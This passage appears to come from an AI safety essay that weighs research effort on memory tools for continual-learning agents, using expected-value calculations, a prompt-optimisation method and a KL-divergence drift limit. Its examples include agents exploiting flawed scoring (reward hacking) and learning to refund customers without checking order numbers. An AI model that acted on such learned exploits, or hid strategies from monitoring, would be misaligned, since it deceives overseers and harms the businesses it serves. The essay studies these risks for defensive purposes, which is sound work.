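Dividing the effort reduces this risk. If half the effort produces half the value, splitting it equally between the two specialised tools yields 4 under text memory, 5 under weights and 5 under a mixture. That is at least as good as the general tool in every case. But a half-built tool may be worth nothing, in which case splitting the effort would produce nothing of value.

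More often, the first months of work on a tool achieve more than later ones. Suppose value grows with the square root of effort and the tools' benefits add up. If $E_i$ is the expected value of tool $i$ in the table, the best share of effort for it is

$$e_i = \frac{E_i^2}{\sum_j E_j^2},$$

which gives about 47% to the memory tool, 28% to the general tool and 25% to the weights tool. In practice the benefits overlap, since a payment check and a search of the notes might both stop the same refund. Still, a modest lead in expected value is a reason to give a tool more effort, and rarely a reason to give it everything.

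### Time, neglect and influence

The table treats all three tools as ready when the design arrives. Suppose the memory tool is certain to be ready if the team starts now and has an 80% chance if it waits until developers have chosen. Starting now adds $0.2 \times 5.2 \approx 1.0$. If the weights tool needs years of research, its chances might be 90% if the team starts now and 30% if it waits, so starting now adds $0.6 \times 3.8 \approx 2.3$. The team could then do better by starting first on the tool with the lower expected value. Waiting saves the team from building a tool that nobody needs, but agents with notes are already in use, so a memory tool can be useful as soon as it is ready.

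Effort also goes further where few people are working. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* says that learning in the weights deserves more attention from alignment researchers than it gets. Defences for note stores are more developed than those for weight updates, so an additional researcher may contribute more by working on weights.

Safety work can also change the probabilities. Suppose better memory tools make developers more comfortable with text memory, and five percentage points of probability move to it from weight updates. The memory tool's expected value then rises to 5.6 and the weights tool's falls to 3.3. The table leaves out the larger benefit, which is that more agents would store their lessons where people can read and delete them.

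### Steering towards text

Aether argues that an early lead for text memory could last. Once agents keep memories in text, developers will build software around them, find ways for agents to share them, and read them when something breaks. Switching to learning in the weights would then be expensive, so a rival design would have to be much better to replace text. Aether compares this with written reasoning, whose usefulness to businesses has made developers slower to replace it with something unreadable. The comparison also shows the limits of such a lead, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though its reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

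Prompt optimisation could make text more competitive. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, propose using it so that a model has to express learned strategies in words. Their method repeats four steps:

1. The model attempts a set of tasks under its current instructions.
2. Software scores the attempts.
3. A second model reads the tasks, answers and scores, and proposes better instructions.
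4. Software keeps the instructions that score best.

To test this, Biddulph and Carroll applied GEPA to tasks whose scoring had exploitable flaws. The resulting instructions described the exploits in plain language, and the researchers could delete those lines and keep the useful advice. At the shop, customer ratings might produce the line "When a customer is upset, refund without asking for the order number." Staff could delete it before the agent used it. A vaguer line such as "resolve complaints quickly" would be easier to miss.

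It is unclear how well the method competes with weight updates. Agrawal and colleagues argue that a model learns more from language than from a bare score, and that prompt evolution can outperform reinforcement learning. But prompts fell short in most settings in the eight-method comparison. Aether reports that Biddulph and Carroll accept that their method doesn't match reinforcement learning on weights, and that one prompt can't practically hold every useful strategy.

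Aether therefore suggests keeping the most safety-critical lessons in text and letting weights learn the rest. *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) already updates prompts and weights together, but it aims for better performance and doesn't reserve any kind of lesson for text. The shop could try to enforce a division by training the weights only on conversations about products and deliveries and putting lessons about payments in the prompt. The habit of skipping lookups could still reach the weights through subliminal learning if an agent with that habit had written the product conversations.

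Another of Aether's suggestions is to limit how far the updated agent may depart from the released one. Software would add up the difference between their probabilities as the agent writes, and let the released model take over once the total passed a threshold. For one decision, a standard measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D = \sum_a p_{\text{new}}(a)\,\log_2\frac{p_{\text{new}}(a)}{p_{\text{old}}(a)}.$$

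If the released agent skips 2% of lookups and the updated one skips 80%, $D$ is about 3.8 bits. A limit of 2 bits per conversation would return that decision to the released agent, while a limit of 5 bits would allow the bad habit. Stopping a one-line lesson would require a very tight limit, which would also block many good lessons.

### Objections to steering

The most practical objection is that competitors will ignore it. If agents that change their weights freely do much better work, an open-source developer may release one, and Aether expects this would pressure other companies to follow. Customers who want cheap, reliable refunds may not care where an agent stores its lessons. A mixed design that keeps payment lessons in text is more likely to survive this competition than an agent confined to text.

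Steering may also speed up dangerous capabilities. Aether notes that reinforcement learning from human feedback made models safe enough for the public to use, but probably also accelerated AI development. Better text memory could also speed up development by making agents more useful. Biddulph and Carroll used GEPA, which was designed to improve performance, to expose misbehaviour, and safety work can just as easily end up improving performance. Aether wants anyone working on safer learning methods to explain why the work won't speed up progress overall, or why the benefit justifies the speed-up.

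Companies may also sell agents with readable notes while using riskier agents internally. Byrnes's argument is strongest for long-running research, the work AI companies most want to automate. For research agents inside such a company, a team might put the chances at 0.2 for text memory, 0.4 for weights and 0.4 for a mixture. The weights tool would then have an expected value of 6.4, compared with 4 for the general tool and 3.2 for the memory tool.
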